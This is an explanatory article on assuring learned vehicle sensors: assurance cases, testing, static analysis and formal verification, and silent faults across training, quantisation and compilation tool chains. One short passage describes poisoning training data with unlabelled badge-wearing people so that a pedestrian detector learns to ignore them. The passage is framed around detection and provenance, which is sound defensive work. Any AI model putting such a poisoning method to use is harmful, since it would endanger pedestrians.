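# Assurance of learned sensors: tool chains, testing, static analysis and formal verification

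## What a learned sensor is and what must be shown about it

A learned sensor is a sensing device, such as a camera or a lidar, together with a trained neural network that turns the device's raw signal into statements about the world, such as "pedestrian, 12 metres ahead". A lidar measures distance with reflected laser light. Driver-assistance systems, delivery robots and experimental landing aids for aircraft all use learned sensors. Downstream software acts on the sensor's output, so if the sensor misses a pedestrian, even a flawless braking system will not brake. Where people can get hurt, engineers need good grounds for believing that the sensor will fail rarely enough. Assurance is the work of supplying those grounds, which must cover the network, the code that runs it and the tools that produced both.

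A neural network is a long, fixed sequence of arithmetic operations, mostly multiplications and additions, that uses adjustable numbers called weights. A modern object detector has millions of them. A training program sets the weights using thousands of images on which people have marked where the pedestrians and cars are. It runs the network on the images, measures how far the output is from the marks, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After many rounds, the engineers stop training and freeze the weights, and the result is the trained model. Inference means running the network on a new image with the weights fixed. The vehicle runs a deployed model, which is the trained model after conversion and compilation for the vehicle's computer. The deployed model may not produce exactly the same numbers as the trained model.

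### The golf cart

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, describe a modified Yamaha golf cart intended as a taxi on private property. Their project, which has the same name (TIGARS for short), brought together the British safety consultancy Adelard, City University in London, the universities of Nagoya and Kanagawa, and the Japanese company Witz. The cart is small and slow, but it has the parts of a much larger autonomous vehicle.

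The cart's camera images go to YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), an open-source network that draws a box around each object and assigns it a category and a confidence score. A stereo camera measures distance from parallax, the shift of an object between the left and right images, and a lidar measures distance independently. The speed control uses both category and distance. The cart slows when the vehicle ahead is too close, speeds up when the gap opens, and brakes to a standstill if anything enters the safety region. When YOLO had detected a vehicle, the designers trusted the lidar's distance more and used the stereo camera's as a check. The lidar also serves as a guard, a separate component that checks the system while it runs and can override it. It covers the camera's blind spot and triggers the brakes if an object breaches the safety distance.

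Parallax and laser ranging use geometry and physics, but classifying pixels as "person" or "car" depends on training alone and is the hardest step to get evidence for.

### The assurance case

An assurance case is a structured argument that connects evidence to a claim about a system, such as that it is acceptably safe in a stated use. The defence, nuclear and medical industries already use the notation that TIGARS adopted. *Disruptive Innovations and Disruptive Assurance* (Bloomfield, Khlaaf and colleagues, 2019) defines the parts of a case. A claim is an assertion about a property of the system or part of it. Evidence is the basis for justifying the claim, and can come from the design, the development process, past experience, testing or formal analysis. An argument links the evidence to the claim, and may be deterministic, probabilistic or qualitative. A claim asserted without justification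 is an assumption.

"The golf cart is adequately safe" is too vague for evidence to support or refute. An engineer would first make it precise, perhaps as "carrying passengers at up to 18 km/h on this site in daylight, the cart hits a person less than once in so many hours". The engineer would then split that into claims about the sensing, the control and the brakes, and keep splitting until a claim is narrow enough for evidence to directly support or refute, such as that the detector finds 99.9% of the pedestrians within 15 metres in 10,000 recorded images.

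Each of these steps needs a side claim to justify it. Where the step goes from evidence to a claim, the side claim is that the evidence can be trusted. The 10,000 images must resemble what the camera meets on the site, the people who labelled them must have done so correctly, the version under test must be the version on the cart, and the program that counted the misses must count correctly. In the first part of the TIGARS notes, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020) say that they often leave side claims out of an outline for brevity, but that a real case would have to state and justify them. A case for a learned sensor has many side claims to justify, because so much software stands between the images and the final percentage.

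The same notes contain a template of an assurance case for a generic autonomous vehicle, with one thread traced from the top claim to evidence about "AI/ML based sensors". The top claim is high confidence that the system meets its key properties. Below it, the case branches into how much trust the system needs, whether it is trustworthy enough to deploy, and whether it will stay that way. The thread follows the deployment branch, where engineers set out the vehicle's architecture and divide the claim among its components. Where a guard monitors a learned component, they must argue that the guard and sensor together satisfy the safety property. They must also show, as for any component, that the sensor's required behaviour is defined and valid, that it behaves that way when deployed, and that it will continue to do so. The evidence can come from dynamic analysis, static analysis and formal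 verification, as it can for conventional software. Bloomfield and colleagues attributed the difficulty of assurance to the nature of the technology and to "the complex tool chains used to develop it". In 2020 they judged the available techniques too immature to support claims about how a learned component behaves.

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote argument templates for the British defence laboratory Dstl that cover safety requirements, hazard analysis and the architecture of a safety monitor around at least one learned element. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) is stricter about the argument's top claim, which it says should identify the versions of the system and the model, the tasks, the operating domain and the criteria for acceptable risk. It also says engineers should not combine evidence without considering dependence, common causes of failure and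 differences in the conditions under which each piece is valid. This matters for learned sensors because a proof about the trained model and a road test of the deployed model concern two different programs, so engineers cannot simply add the results together.

### How rare a failure, and which kinds of error

How strong the evidence must be depends on how much harm a failure could do. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) start from the purpose of the system. Engineers then identify and quantify the hazards, and derive from them the level of dependability they need. Elsewhere, Bloomfield and Rushby use a scale from weak assurance, at a failure rate of about 10⁻³, to strong assurance, at about 10⁻⁹. If these rates are read as failures per hour of operation, weak assurance allows one failure in roughly six weeks of continuous running, and strong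 assurance allows one in about 114,000 years. Civil aviation applies the stricter figure to catastrophic failures. A slow taxi on private ground and a driverless car on a motorway may need different levels of assurance, but road testing alone cannot demonstrate a failure rate anywhere near 10⁻⁹.

Bloomfield and Rushby also divide verification into three tasks, intent, correctness and innocuity. The labels come from the Overarching Properties, a scheme that specialists from industry and government developed under the sponsorship of the US Federal Aviation Administration and first presented in public in 2016. Daw and Holloway, in *From Skepticism to Understanding*, give the exact definitions:

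- Intent: the defined intended behaviour, meaning the written record, is correct and complete with respect to the desired behaviour. Desired behaviour covers the needs and constraints of everyone with a stake in the system, including those that come from the safety assessment and from regulations.
- Correctness: the implementation is correct with respect to that written record under foreseeable operating conditions, which include all known abnormal ones.
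- Innocuity: any part of the implementation that the written record does not require has no unacceptable impact.

If the golf cart's requirements give a stopping distance for dry tarmac but the site has wet grass, that is a failure of intent, even if the programmer follows the requirements exactly. An arithmetic error is a failure of correctness. A forgotten diagnostic mode that releases the brakes is a failure of innocuity, and tests written from the requirements would probably never trigger it.

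### Three methods on a braking routine

Consider a conventional braking routine for the cart, a few lines of the programming language C. It receives the distance *d* to the nearest obstacle and the cart's speed *v*, and it returns "brake" whenever *d* is less than the stopping distance

*v·t* + *v*²/(2*a*),

where *t* is the delay before the brakes act and *a* is the deceleration they achieve. Take a speed of 5 metres per second, a delay of half a second and a deceleration of 2.5 metres per second squared. The cart then travels 2.5 metres before the brakes act and 5 metres while they slow it, so the routine should return "brake" at any distance under 7.5 metres.

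Now suppose the programmer stores speed in whole centimetres per second on a small processor with signed 16-bit integers, which cannot exceed 32,767. At 5 metres per second the stored speed is 500. Its square, 250,000, is too large, and on most such processors it wraps round to −12,144. The routine then computes a threshold of 226 centimetres instead of 750, so at full speed the cart starts braking about five metres too late. This is a silent fault, because the program neither crashes nor gives a warning.

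Dynamic analysis means learning about software by running it. At 1.5 metres per second, the routine gives the right answer at every distance, because the square of 150 still fits. But at 5 metres per second with an obstacle 4 metres away, it doesn't brake, which proves it has a fault. Running the routine on the real processor also tests the effects of the compiler, hardware and timing, which inspecting the source code leaves out. However, testing can rarely cover every possible input. Two sixteen-bit inputs have about 4.3 billion combinations, which a fast computer could still try one by one, but few programs have inputs that small.

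Static analysis examines the code without running it. A simple analyser tracks ranges instead of single values. If *v* lies between 0 and 600, then *v*² lies between 0 and 360,000. The upper end exceeds 32,767, so the tool raises an alarm at the multiplication, and this one check covers every speed in the range. The check uses no knowledge of braking, so it cannot detect a wrong formula. If the programmer had written 4*a* instead of 2*a* and used wider integers, the analyser would report nothing.

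The example has a real precedent. An arithmetic overflow led to the destruction of the Ariane 5 rocket on its maiden flight (IEEE CSS, 2019). Airbus has applied the static analyser Astrée to its own flight software. *Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software* (Souyris and Delmas) explains that the tool's purpose is to prove the absence of run-time errors in control programs written in C, a language in which a program's behaviour is undefined after such an error. On the fly-by-wire control code of the Airbus A380, the analysis took 14 hours and produced no false positives, according to IEEE CSS.

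The meaning of such a result depends on whether the analysis is sound and whether it is complete. A sound analysis never declares a property true when it is false. Meyer's *Soundness and Completeness* describes soundness as reporting all errors and completeness as reporting only errors. Rice's theorem rules out having both in general for any sufficiently interesting question about programs. The range analyser is not complete. Suppose a program divides by the difference between two readings, each from 0 to 100, after an earlier line has ensured that they differ. The ranges alone still allow a difference of zero, so the tool raises an alarm about a safe division. Meyer considers such false alarms less damaging than missed errors, but warns that people soon abandon a tool that floods them with irrelevant warnings. Testing is complete but not sound. A failed test exposes a real fault, provided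 that the output is judged correctly, but other faults may remain however many tests pass. The Software Engineering Institute (SEI) at Carnegie Mellon University reverses Meyer's terms, calling a tool "complete" if it finds all violations and "sound" if it raises no false alarms.

Formal verification goes further than range checking by proving that a program satisfies a precisely stated property for every input in a stated set. Someone must first write that property. For the braking routine, it could be that, for every speed from 0 to 600 and every distance the variable can hold, the routine returns "brake" exactly when *d* is below the stopping distance. In Frama-C, a platform for analysing C code, an engineer writes the property as an annotation in the specification language ACSL. *AutoICE* (2025) describes the next steps. A plug-in reasons backwards from the required result to the condition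 that must hold at the start, generating proof obligations, the logical statements that must hold if the code is to meet its annotation. Theorem provers such as Z3 then try to prove each obligation, or a person proves it with a proof assistant. The code counts as formally verified only once every obligation has a proof. With checks for run-time errors switched on, the sixteen-bit version fails at the square, and wider integers fix this. The version with 4*a* also fails because it contradicts the annotation, so formal verification catches the wrong formula that range analysis missed.

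A contract extends the same style of reasoning to a whole vehicle. It pairs an assumption about the surroundings with a guarantee that holds as long as the assumption does. In the braking study of *Specification-Guided Critical Scenario Identification for Automated Driving* (2023), the assumption limits how hard the car in front may brake, and the guarantee is that the car behind keeps a safe distance. *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) gives a more detailed contract. Its supervisor is always in exactly one of three modes (moving, decelerating or stopped) and commands a stop on an urgent signal, and the goal is clearance from a "detected obstacle" at every time step. The contract uses the measured distance, so the guarantee does not cover an obstacle that no sensor has detected or a pedestrian whom the network has missed.

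### A pedestrian detector in place of the routine

If a pedestrian detector replaces the braking routine, the input becomes a camera image. An image of, say, 640 by 480 pixels with three colour values per pixel contains 921,600 numbers. The output is a list of boxes labelled "person", each with a score.

Formal methods traditionally depend on engineers being able to infer what a program does from its design and source code. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that this is not possible for learned systems, whose design determines "how they learn, but not what they will learn". Engineers could read the braking formula in the braking code. The YOLO program that the TIGARS engineers analysed, by contrast, is C and C++ code that loads a file of weights and applies them to an image. With a different file, the same code detects different things or nothing useful. An analyser can still establish that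 the multiplications stay within their arrays, but whether the program outputs "person" when a person stands in front of the camera depends on the weights, and no engineer can work that out by reading several million numbers. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that engineers can assure traditional software because they know exactly how it works, but have to treat learned components as untrusted black boxes, with external checks or guards at run time. They concede that a guard may itself need AI, because perception without it is difficult.

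Learned sensors also lack a written requirement. To prove that a detector finds pedestrians, an engineer would need a rule that sorts every possible array of 921,600 numbers into those that show a pedestrian and those that do not. No one has such a rule. "An upright figure between one and two metres tall" excludes a toddler, a wheelchair user, a worker kneeling over a drain and someone whose legs are all that show beneath a van door. It also includes statues and life-size advertisements. Better wording would fix some of these errors and introduce others, and even a perfect definition of a pedestrian would still have to be translated into pixel values, including for images taken in rain, at dusk or through a dirty lens. Developers train a network largely because they cannot write the rule. Bloomfield and colleagues called perception algorithms "notoriously difficult to specify, let alone,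 verify" in 2019, and a year later the TIGARS notes suggested that vision systems may be intrinsically unverifiable against the properties that matter for a vehicle's safety.

That suggestion applies to perception, not to all neural networks. Daw and Holloway mention an airborne collision-avoidance network that mimics a validated logic table. The table serves as the requirement, and engineers can compare the network with it. For pedestrian detection, the nearest substitute is the collection of labelled images, which sets the requirement by example, one image at a time. A test therefore checks the network against a box that a person drew on the image, rather than against a formula.

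All three verification tasks are harder for a learned sensor. Intent cannot be established in its strict form, since the record of intended behaviour cannot be complete. Engineers can check correctness only against the parts of that behaviour they can state, such as a detection rate on a fixed set of images. They also cannot show innocuity as they would for ordinary code, by deleting the lines that no requirement calls for. The TIGARS analysis used weights trained on COCO, a public set of everyday photographs whose categories include beds and refrigerators, which a taxi does not need to recognise. An engineer can suppress the "bed" output, but the weights behind it are also used to detect "car" and "person". The unneeded categories caused errors in laboratory tests, where the cart's detector often labelled a panel with a printed car on it as a bed.

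One of the aircraft examples that Daw and Holloway collect had the opposite result. A neural network monitored battery health in an aircraft's backup power supply. Its innocuity could be established, but its intent and correctness could not be fully demonstrated because of doubts about how representative the data were. Innocuity alone would not be enough for a pedestrian detector, because the cart depends on the detector to find people.

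### The network, the supporting code and the tools

In a learned sensor, the source code no longer defines the function, and engineers have no complete requirement to check the function against. They therefore have three separate objects to analyse, and the methods do not apply equally to all three.

The trained network is a mathematical function, fixed once training stops. Engineers can test it on as many images as they can label. They can also prove statements about it that don't refer to concepts such as "pedestrian". For example, they can prove that changing an image by less than a certain amount does not alter the network's answer. Bloomfield and colleagues doubted that properties of this sort have much to do with safety. Source-code analysis does not cover the network, because the weights are data.

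The supporting code around the network is conventional software that reads the camera, resizes the image, loads the weights, carries out the arithmetic and turns raw scores into boxes. The three methods can establish everything about this code that they established about the braking routine, including what they showed about overflows. The effort is worthwhile because a memory fault during loading can give a well-trained network the wrong weights.

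The tools that made the weights and the code, from the labelling program to the compiler, mostly stay on the developers' computers, but their faults can still affect the vehicle. An arithmetic error during training may produce slightly worse weights. Examining the code on the vehicle will not reveal the error, because the weights file contains no record of what the numbers should have been. The tools also produce much of the evidence used to assess the sensor. If the program that counts missed pedestrians runs on the framework that trained the network, one fault in that framework can both degrade the detector and distort the measurement of its performance.

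## How the tool chain turns data into a running sensor

Suppose the golf cart's engineers train their own pedestrian detector. They record images on the site, have people label them, train a network and convert it to run on the cart's small computer. The tool chain is all the software between the raw data and the running sensor. Bloomfield and colleagues noted in 2020 that much of this software is written in Python, and that they knew of no formally based static analysis for Python. They advised organisations to consider rewriting any deployed safety-critical part in a language that allows verification.

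The table follows the detector through each stage.

| Stage | Input | Output | Typical fault | Does the fault announce itself? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recording | Light reaching the camera | Time-stamped images | Camera and lidar clocks drift apart | Rarely |
| Labelling | Images | Boxes with categories | A labeller overlooks a pedestrian | No |
| Splitting | Labelled images | Training set and test set | Near-identical images land in both | No, and the test score rises |
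| Augmentation | Training images and boxes | Altered copies | The code mirrors the image but not the box | No |
| Training | Training set, network design, starting weights | Trained model | A wrong index in the training code | Only if training crashes or collapses |
| Export | Trained model | ONNX file | The exporter lacks an operation, or translates it slightly differently | A missing operation stops the export; a different translation does not |
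| Quantisation | ONNX file and sample images | Model with 8-bit numbers | Steps too coarse for the scores | No |
| Compilation | 8-bit model | Program for the cart's chip | An optimisation changes the result | A crash does; wrong numbers do not |
| Resizing | Camera image | Image of the size the network expects | The code stretches the image | No |
| Runtime | Compiled program and resized image | Raw boxes and scores | Answers arrive late | Only if something checks the time |
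| Box filtering | Raw boxes and scores | Final list of pedestrians | The filter deletes one of two people standing close together | No |

Someone has to fix a tool that crashes before work can continue, so silent faults are the most likely to reach the cart.

### Labels and splits

KITTI, a public set of street scenes filmed from a car, dates from 2012 and is still a standard for training and comparing detectors. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025) rechecked its pedestrian labels in *From Label Error Detection to Correction*. Several people searched each image for humans. Then 11 people answered each of a few short questions about every box, such as whether it held a real human and what that person was doing. The answers gave each box a probability of containing a pedestrian.

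The comparison covered 1,497 images with 896 original pedestrian labels. It found 228 pedestrians with no box and 156 with a badly placed one. These counts exclude figures under 25 pixels tall, regions that KITTI marks as "don't care", and boxes with a probability below 0.5. Raising the probability limit to 0.8 reduces the total from 384 errors to 206, while removing the limits on size and region increases it to 862. The error rate is between 18% and 49%, depending on these limits. The lower rate is a fairer measure of KITTI's labellers, because their guidelines excluded very small figures. But training treats any person without a box as background unless the code skips that region.

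A follow-up, *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026), covers all categories in four public datasets. It puts the number of missing boxes at 57.4% of the original labels in KITTI and 44.1% in COCO. Among clear objects at least 40 pixels tall, the figures are only 2.4% and 7.3%, so most of the missing boxes are for small or ambiguous objects. Wrong categories are rare, at 2.6% or less in every dataset. *AutoVDC* (2025) also describes errors in existing KITTI labels, including boxes around objects that are almost completely hidden and a van labelled as a car.

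Bad labels also distort measurements of the finished detector's performance. The usual measure is average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that rises with correct detections and falls with false alarms. One YOLO version trained on KITTI's original labels scored 74.7 against those labels and 26.7 against the new ones, partly because the new labels include objects that KITTI had deliberately left out. The same design's score fell from 51.7 to 47.8 on COCO and rose from 38.1 to 44.4 on Cityscapes, another set of street scenes. Penquitt and colleagues describe the ranking of the detectors as largely stable, but on KITTI, Grounding DINO, a detector that searches for objects named in a text prompt, moved from fourth place to first.

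Software can help with the rechecking by listing places where a detector's output differs from the labels. In the 2025 study, such methods missed up to 66% of the errors, and cheap relabelling introduced more errors than it removed.

After labelling, the engineers set some images aside as a test set and train on the rest. The cart travels at 5 metres per second and records 30 images per second, so it moves only 17 centimetres between images. If the engineers split the images at random, almost every test image has a nearly identical one in the training set, and the test score mostly measures how well the model has memorised its training images. Keeping all the images from one day or one drive in the same set avoids this. Static analysers can detect some kinds of code that leak information from the test set into training.

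Augmentation means adding altered copies of the training images, for example mirrored or darkened ones. In an image 640 pixels wide, a pedestrian between columns 100 and 140 moves to columns 500 to 540 when the code mirrors the image. If the code doesn't also move the box that labels the pedestrian, the box marks an empty path as a pedestrian. If this happens in one image out of fifty, the detector will probably still train but score slightly lower.

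### Why training is unlike compiling

A compiler translates source code into machine instructions, and the source code specifies what those instructions must do. If the source adds two numbers and the compiled program subtracts them, the compiler is wrong, and a single test can prove it. Training also turns input files into something a computer can run, but those files don't specify what the weights should be. The engineers have only examples and an average score. If a network scores 71 and a correct training program would have produced one that scores 73, they can't notice the difference because they have never seen the correct program's result.

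Training also tends to hide faults in its own code. If the code gets some of the weight updates slightly wrong, or feeds the network useless information, the other updates still reduce the error and the weights adapt to the fault.

*EviScope* (Lyu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case in which a small module was added to a detector for trucks that combines cameras with radar. The module was meant to look up the radar reflections around each candidate object, but an early version used the wrong coordinates and read the same small part of the radar map for every object. It "trained without complaint" and scored 39.34 on NDS, a measure that combines average precision with errors in properties such as position, size and speed. The same detector without the module averaged 38.13 over seven runs, so a team that judged by the score alone would have preferred the faulty version.

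### Why two identical runs give different networks

A fault shows up in the score only if its effect is large compared with the score's chance variation. Some of this variation comes from deliberate randomness, since the program draws the starting weights at random and shuffles the images. Both depend on a seed, the number that starts the random-number generator. Fixing the seed makes these choices repeatable, but training can still give different results because computers round as they add, so a sum can change with the order of its terms.

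A 32-bit floating-point number holds about seven decimal digits. Around 100,000,000, the numbers it can represent lie 8 apart, so adding 1 to 10⁸ gives 10⁸ again. Hence

(10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸ = 0, but (10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 = 1.

The order in which a computer adds numbers can change the result. Networks usually train on graphics processors (GPUs), which divide a long sum among thousands of parallel threads and may add the partial results in whatever order the threads finish. The results typically differ only in the last digits, but each training step starts from the previous step's weights, so the differences can grow. *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024) describes 1,000 trainings of one network that produced 1,000 different sets of weights, although a single parallel sum was the only source of variation.

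Pham, Qian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems and Opportunities in Training Deep Learning Software Systems*, identified two more ways in which tools make training results vary. Parallel loading can change the order in which images reach the network. Libraries also time several versions of an operation at the start of a run and keep the fastest, which may differ between runs. The team trained one image classifier 16 times with the same seeds, software and GPU model. Accuracy ranged from 77.3% to 80.2% overall, and from 38.1% to 90.5% for pictures of camels. Accuracy varies more easily for a single category because it has few test images, but a range that wide would matter a great deal if the category were "pedestrian". The team also surveyed 901 researchers and practitioners, and 83.8% did not know that tools cause such variation or were unsure about it.

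Average accuracy can also stay the same while individual answers change. In *Randomness in Neural Network Training*, Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained a larger classifier five times with fixed seeds, so that only the tools added noise. Accuracy averaged 76.60%, with a standard deviation of just 0.05 percentage points, but any two of the networks disagreed on an average of 14.68% of the test images. If detectors behave the same way, retraining could change which pedestrians a detector misses without changing its detection rate. The old network's test results would then be of little use for predicting how the new one handles a particular scene.

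More recent work confirms the effect but reports a smaller slowdown from removing it. In *Investigating the Impact of Randomness on Reproducibility in Computer Vision*, Eryılmaz, Koraş and colleagues (2024) made 480 training runs on everyday photographs, concrete cracks and mammograms. With the seed fixed, GPU randomness alone shifted scores by up to 4.77%, with the largest shift on the mammograms. A deterministic mode, which restricts the GPU to operations that give the same result every time, lengthened training on the mammograms by about 16% at most. Zhuang and colleagues had measured 1% to 111% more GPU time for ten common networks, and about seven and a half times the normal time for one test network on an older GPU.

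Studies of object detectors usually change the seed as well, so their figures mix deliberate randomness with noise from the tools:

- The seven runs without the radar module in Lyu and colleagues spanned 1.51 points of NDS.
- Five runs of a street-scene detector in *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) averaged 51.46 in average precision, with a spread of 0.82.
- In *TREND* (2024), five trainings of a lidar detector from random starting weights gave a standard deviation of 0.10 points for vehicles and 0.93 for pedestrians.
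- Detectors trained on COCO in *Order Matters* (2026) varied much less, with standard deviations of 0.06 to 0.15 points over three seeds.

COCO's score is probably steadier because the dataset is large and the score is an average over 80 categories. An engineer who cares about pedestrians at one site has less data and only one category to score.

With the coordinates corrected, the radar module appeared to add about 1.5 points in the first two comparisons by Lyu and colleagues. Over seven comparisons, the gain shrank to 0.31, with a standard error of 0.36. They estimate that a gain of that size would need about 40 pairs of runs to reach twice its standard error. A fault in the training code that lowered the score by 0.3 points would be about as hard to detect, and few teams will do the roughly 80 training runs needed to find it.

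### Export and quantisation

When training ends, the model exists only inside the training framework, such as PyTorch. To run it elsewhere, engineers export it to ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), a file format that stores a network as a graph of standard operations together with its weights. If the exporter has no equivalent for an operation, it normally stops with an error message. Other faults are easier to miss. Some exporters record the operations that the network performs on one sample image, so if the code branches depending on the image, the file contains only the branch taken for that sample.

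*An Empirical Study of Challenges in Converting Deep Learning Models* (2022) compared five networks, each trained in two frameworks, before and after conversion to ONNX. In ordinary cases, the average accuracy was identical to two decimal places in every comparison. The networks were small image and text classifiers, without the box filtering that a detector needs.

Quantisation has larger effects. It replaces 32-bit numbers with shorter ones, usually of 8 bits, which can take only 256 values. The tool chooses a step *s* and stores each number *x* as the nearest whole number of steps:

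*q* = round(*x*/*s*), which the program later reads back as *s·q*.

The rounding error is at most half a step. Suppose the detector gives a pedestrian a score of 0.52, and the cart accepts only scores greater than 0.50. With steps of 0.05, the score rounds to 0.50, an error of only 0.02, and the program discards the detection without a warning.

Eight bits are enough to store scores between 0 and 1 if the scores have their own step size. The step is then about 0.004, and 0.52 is stored as roughly 0.522. Scores can be lost when they share a step with much larger numbers. *CucumberVision at the Edge* (2026) describes a detector that measures cucumbers on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer. Its last layer put box coordinates from 0 to 640 in the same block of numbers as the scores, and the tool set a step of 7.71 for the whole block. A confident score of 0.85 is about a ninth of that step,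 so it was rounded to zero, and the quantised detector found nothing in any image. No step that covered the coordinates could have preserved the scores, because 255 steps reach 640 only if each is at least 2.51, and 0.85 still rounds to zero. Leaving the last layer in 32-bit form solved the problem.

A detector that never finds anything fails its first test, but a partial loss of performance is harder to spot. To choose the quantisation steps, most tools run the network on sample images and record the range of values in each layer, a process called calibration. In *Moving Like a Human* (2026), a person detector for small drones scored 0.702 before quantisation, on a scale from 0 to 1. After quantisation, it scored 0.694 when calibration used the full range of values and 0.361 when it used the library's default method. The weights were the same in both cases.

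Even good quantisation can shift the scores. In *AI-Based On-Board Maritime Object Detection for Earth Observation Payload Data Reduction* (2026), quantisation lowered the average precision of a ship detector for satellites from 86% to 81%. Of the ships that both versions found, three quarters received a lower score from the quantised one, so more of them fell below the acceptance threshold of 0.30. Lowering the threshold to 0.10 recovered most of the missed ships but caused more false alarms. If an engineer sets the cart's threshold on the trained model and doesn't recheck it after quantisation, the detector will miss more pedestrians than expected from the tests.

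Engineers accept these losses because quantised networks are faster. In *Quantization Robustness to Input Degradations for Object Detection*, Karimov, Imani and Kazakov (2025) found that quantising YOLO models of several sizes made them 1.5 to 3.3 times faster and lowered their average precision on clean images by about 3 to 7%. On the Raspberry Pi, the cucumber detector took 1.93 seconds per image before quantisation. At 5 metres per second, the golf cart would travel 9.6 metres in that time, more than its stopping distance of 7.5 metres.

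### Compilation, runtime and the code around the network

A neural-network compiler merges operations, rearranges loops and emits instructions for one particular chip. Rearranging loops changes the order in which numbers are added, so even a correct compiler may change the last digits of the output. Engineers therefore can't require the deployed model's outputs to match the original model's bit for bit. They have to choose a tolerance, and a compiler fault whose effect stays within it will pass the check. Researchers have found many faults in converters and compilers.

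The runtime is the program on the cart that loads the compiled network, feeds it images and collects the results. Running out of memory usually causes a visible error, but a late result looks like any other. At full speed, the cart has moved 2.5 metres by the time a box is half a second old, so the supporting code has to compare time stamps to detect late results.

Before the network runs, supporting code resizes the camera image. Suppose the camera delivers 1,920 by 1,080 pixels and the network expects 640 by 480. If the training code shrank both sides by a factor of three and filled the remaining rows with grey, a pedestrian 30 pixels wide and 90 tall came out as 10 by 30. If the code on the cart stretches the image to fit, the same pedestrian comes out as 10 by 40. People in the network's input are then a third taller than they were in its training images. The network still returns boxes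 and scores, though the scores may be lower. Swapping the red and blue channels is another common mistake that raises no error.

A detector often draws several boxes around one person, so after the network has run, a filter called non-maximum suppression removes the duplicates. The filter keeps the box with the highest score and deletes every other box that overlaps it too much. It measures overlap as the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. For example, two people standing side by side might each have a box 40 pixels wide and 100 pixels tall, with one box 10 pixels to the right of the other. The boxes share 3,000 pixels and together cover 5,000, an overlap of 0.6. With a limit of 0.5, the filter deletes the box with the lower score, and the detector reports only one of the two people.

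Because the filter makes yes-or-no decisions, tiny numerical differences can have visible effects. *Detectable by Design* (2026) reports on a network that picks out distinctive points on three-dimensional shapes. The order of a parallel sum made the network's output differ by less than 0.0003 between two runs with the same seed. This difference occasionally flipped a decision in the filter, but it changed only 0.1% of the selected points on average.

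### What records and rebuilds can restore

A provenance record lists where each image came from, who labelled it and under which instructions, and which software versions, settings and seeds produced each later file. Engineers can add a cryptographic hash of every file, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the file changes. They can then trace a missed pedestrian to a batch of bad labels, find every model trained on those labels, and confirm that the file on the cart is the one they tested. The record doesn't show whether a label is right, so hashing every file in KITTI would not fix its missing pedestrian labels.

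A build is reproducible if anyone with the same source, tools and settings gets bit-for-bit identical output. Two teams can then build separately and compare their files, and a mismatch shows that some input or tool differs. Reproducible builds are practical for the supporting code, and can also work for export, quantisation and compilation if the compiler does not choose its operations by timing them. Reproducible training requires deterministic operations and, in practice, the same hardware and library versions.

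A reproducible training run also reproduces its faults, so the misdirected radar module would have produced the same wrong weights every time. Repeating the run after a correction does not isolate the effect of the fault, because almost any change to the arithmetic can alter the course of training, much as a new seed would. The engineers still need several runs before and after the correction.

Deliberate tampering is harder to find than accidental error, because the attacker can choose a fault that the test set will not reveal. If someone adds a few hundred images of people wearing a certain yellow badge and leaves those people unlabelled, the network may learn to ignore anyone with the badge. The test set contains no badges, so the score stays normal. Hashes expose the change only if the attacker altered the files after the engineers hashed them, so they don't help if the attacker worked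 for the labelling company. A record of who labelled what would narrow the search once someone became suspicious. Bloomfield and colleagues suggested that formal methods could do much to ensure the provenance of training and data processing. These methods could prove that the software handled every file as intended, but people would still have to look at the images to find the unlabelled people.

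## Faults found in the tool chain

The golf cart's engineers would download their converter and compiler rather than write them. The developers of such tools keep public lists of reported faults, usually on GitHub. Several research teams have read hundreds of these reports and sorted them by cause and effect. Other teams generate test programs to find unreported faults, and Google has published findings on faults in the compiler for its own AI chips.

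### Converters

Jajal, Kocinare and colleagues (2024), in *Interoperability in Deep Learning*, examined the two main converters to the ONNX format, one from PyTorch and the other from TensorFlow, a rival framework. For each converter, they randomly sampled 100 closed issues that had a linked code change, so that they had enough information to identify the cause.

Of the 200 failures, 148 (74%) arose in node conversion, the step that replaces each of the framework's operations with an ONNX equivalent. The two sets of operations often don't match one to one. For example, PyTorch has a single function that finds the largest value in each row and its position, which the converter has to build from two ONNX operations. Across all 200 failures, the converter crashed in 112 (56%) and produced a valid file containing a network that computes something different in 65 (33%). Almost half of those incorrect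 models came from mishandled types, such as the kind of number an array holds.

These shares describe failures that users reported, so they don't show how often an ordinary conversion goes wrong. To measure that, the team used differential testing, which means giving the same input to two implementations that should agree and investigating any difference. They converted models in bulk and compared the outputs before and after conversion. The outputs differed for 20 of 1,605 real models from the public collection Hugging Face (about 1%) and for 320 of 3,544 randomly generated models (9%). Some of these differences may be harmless rounding, because the team counted a difference of 10⁻⁷ in any output number, and neighbouring 32-bit numbers just above 1 are further apart than that. But the team tested the real models only on the sample inputs that their owners supplied, and other inputs might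 have revealed more differences.

The team found only a weak correlation between large updates to the ONNX standard and later failures. No single operation explained the incorrect models, but those models shared certain sequences of operations. An engineer who confirms only that the converter supports every operation in a detector has not checked whether it handles combinations of them correctly.

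### PyTorch's compiler

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler*, looked only at silent faults. PyTorch's compiler, torch.compile, starts by capturing a network's operations as a graph. The team searched two years of issues, up to April 2025, and narrowed 2,542 candidates down to 116 confirmed faults that produced wrong outputs and had a clear cause. They fall into these groups:

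- Operator faults (37.9%): the compiler translates an operation wrongly, often only for unusual settings or extreme values.
- Memory faults (33.6%): the compiler loses track of which arrays share memory, or of how an array is laid out in it.
- Graph faults (19.8%): the compiler captures the wrong computation, or reuses an earlier graph that no longer applies.
- Other faults (8.6%): these involve number precision, compiler settings or external libraries.

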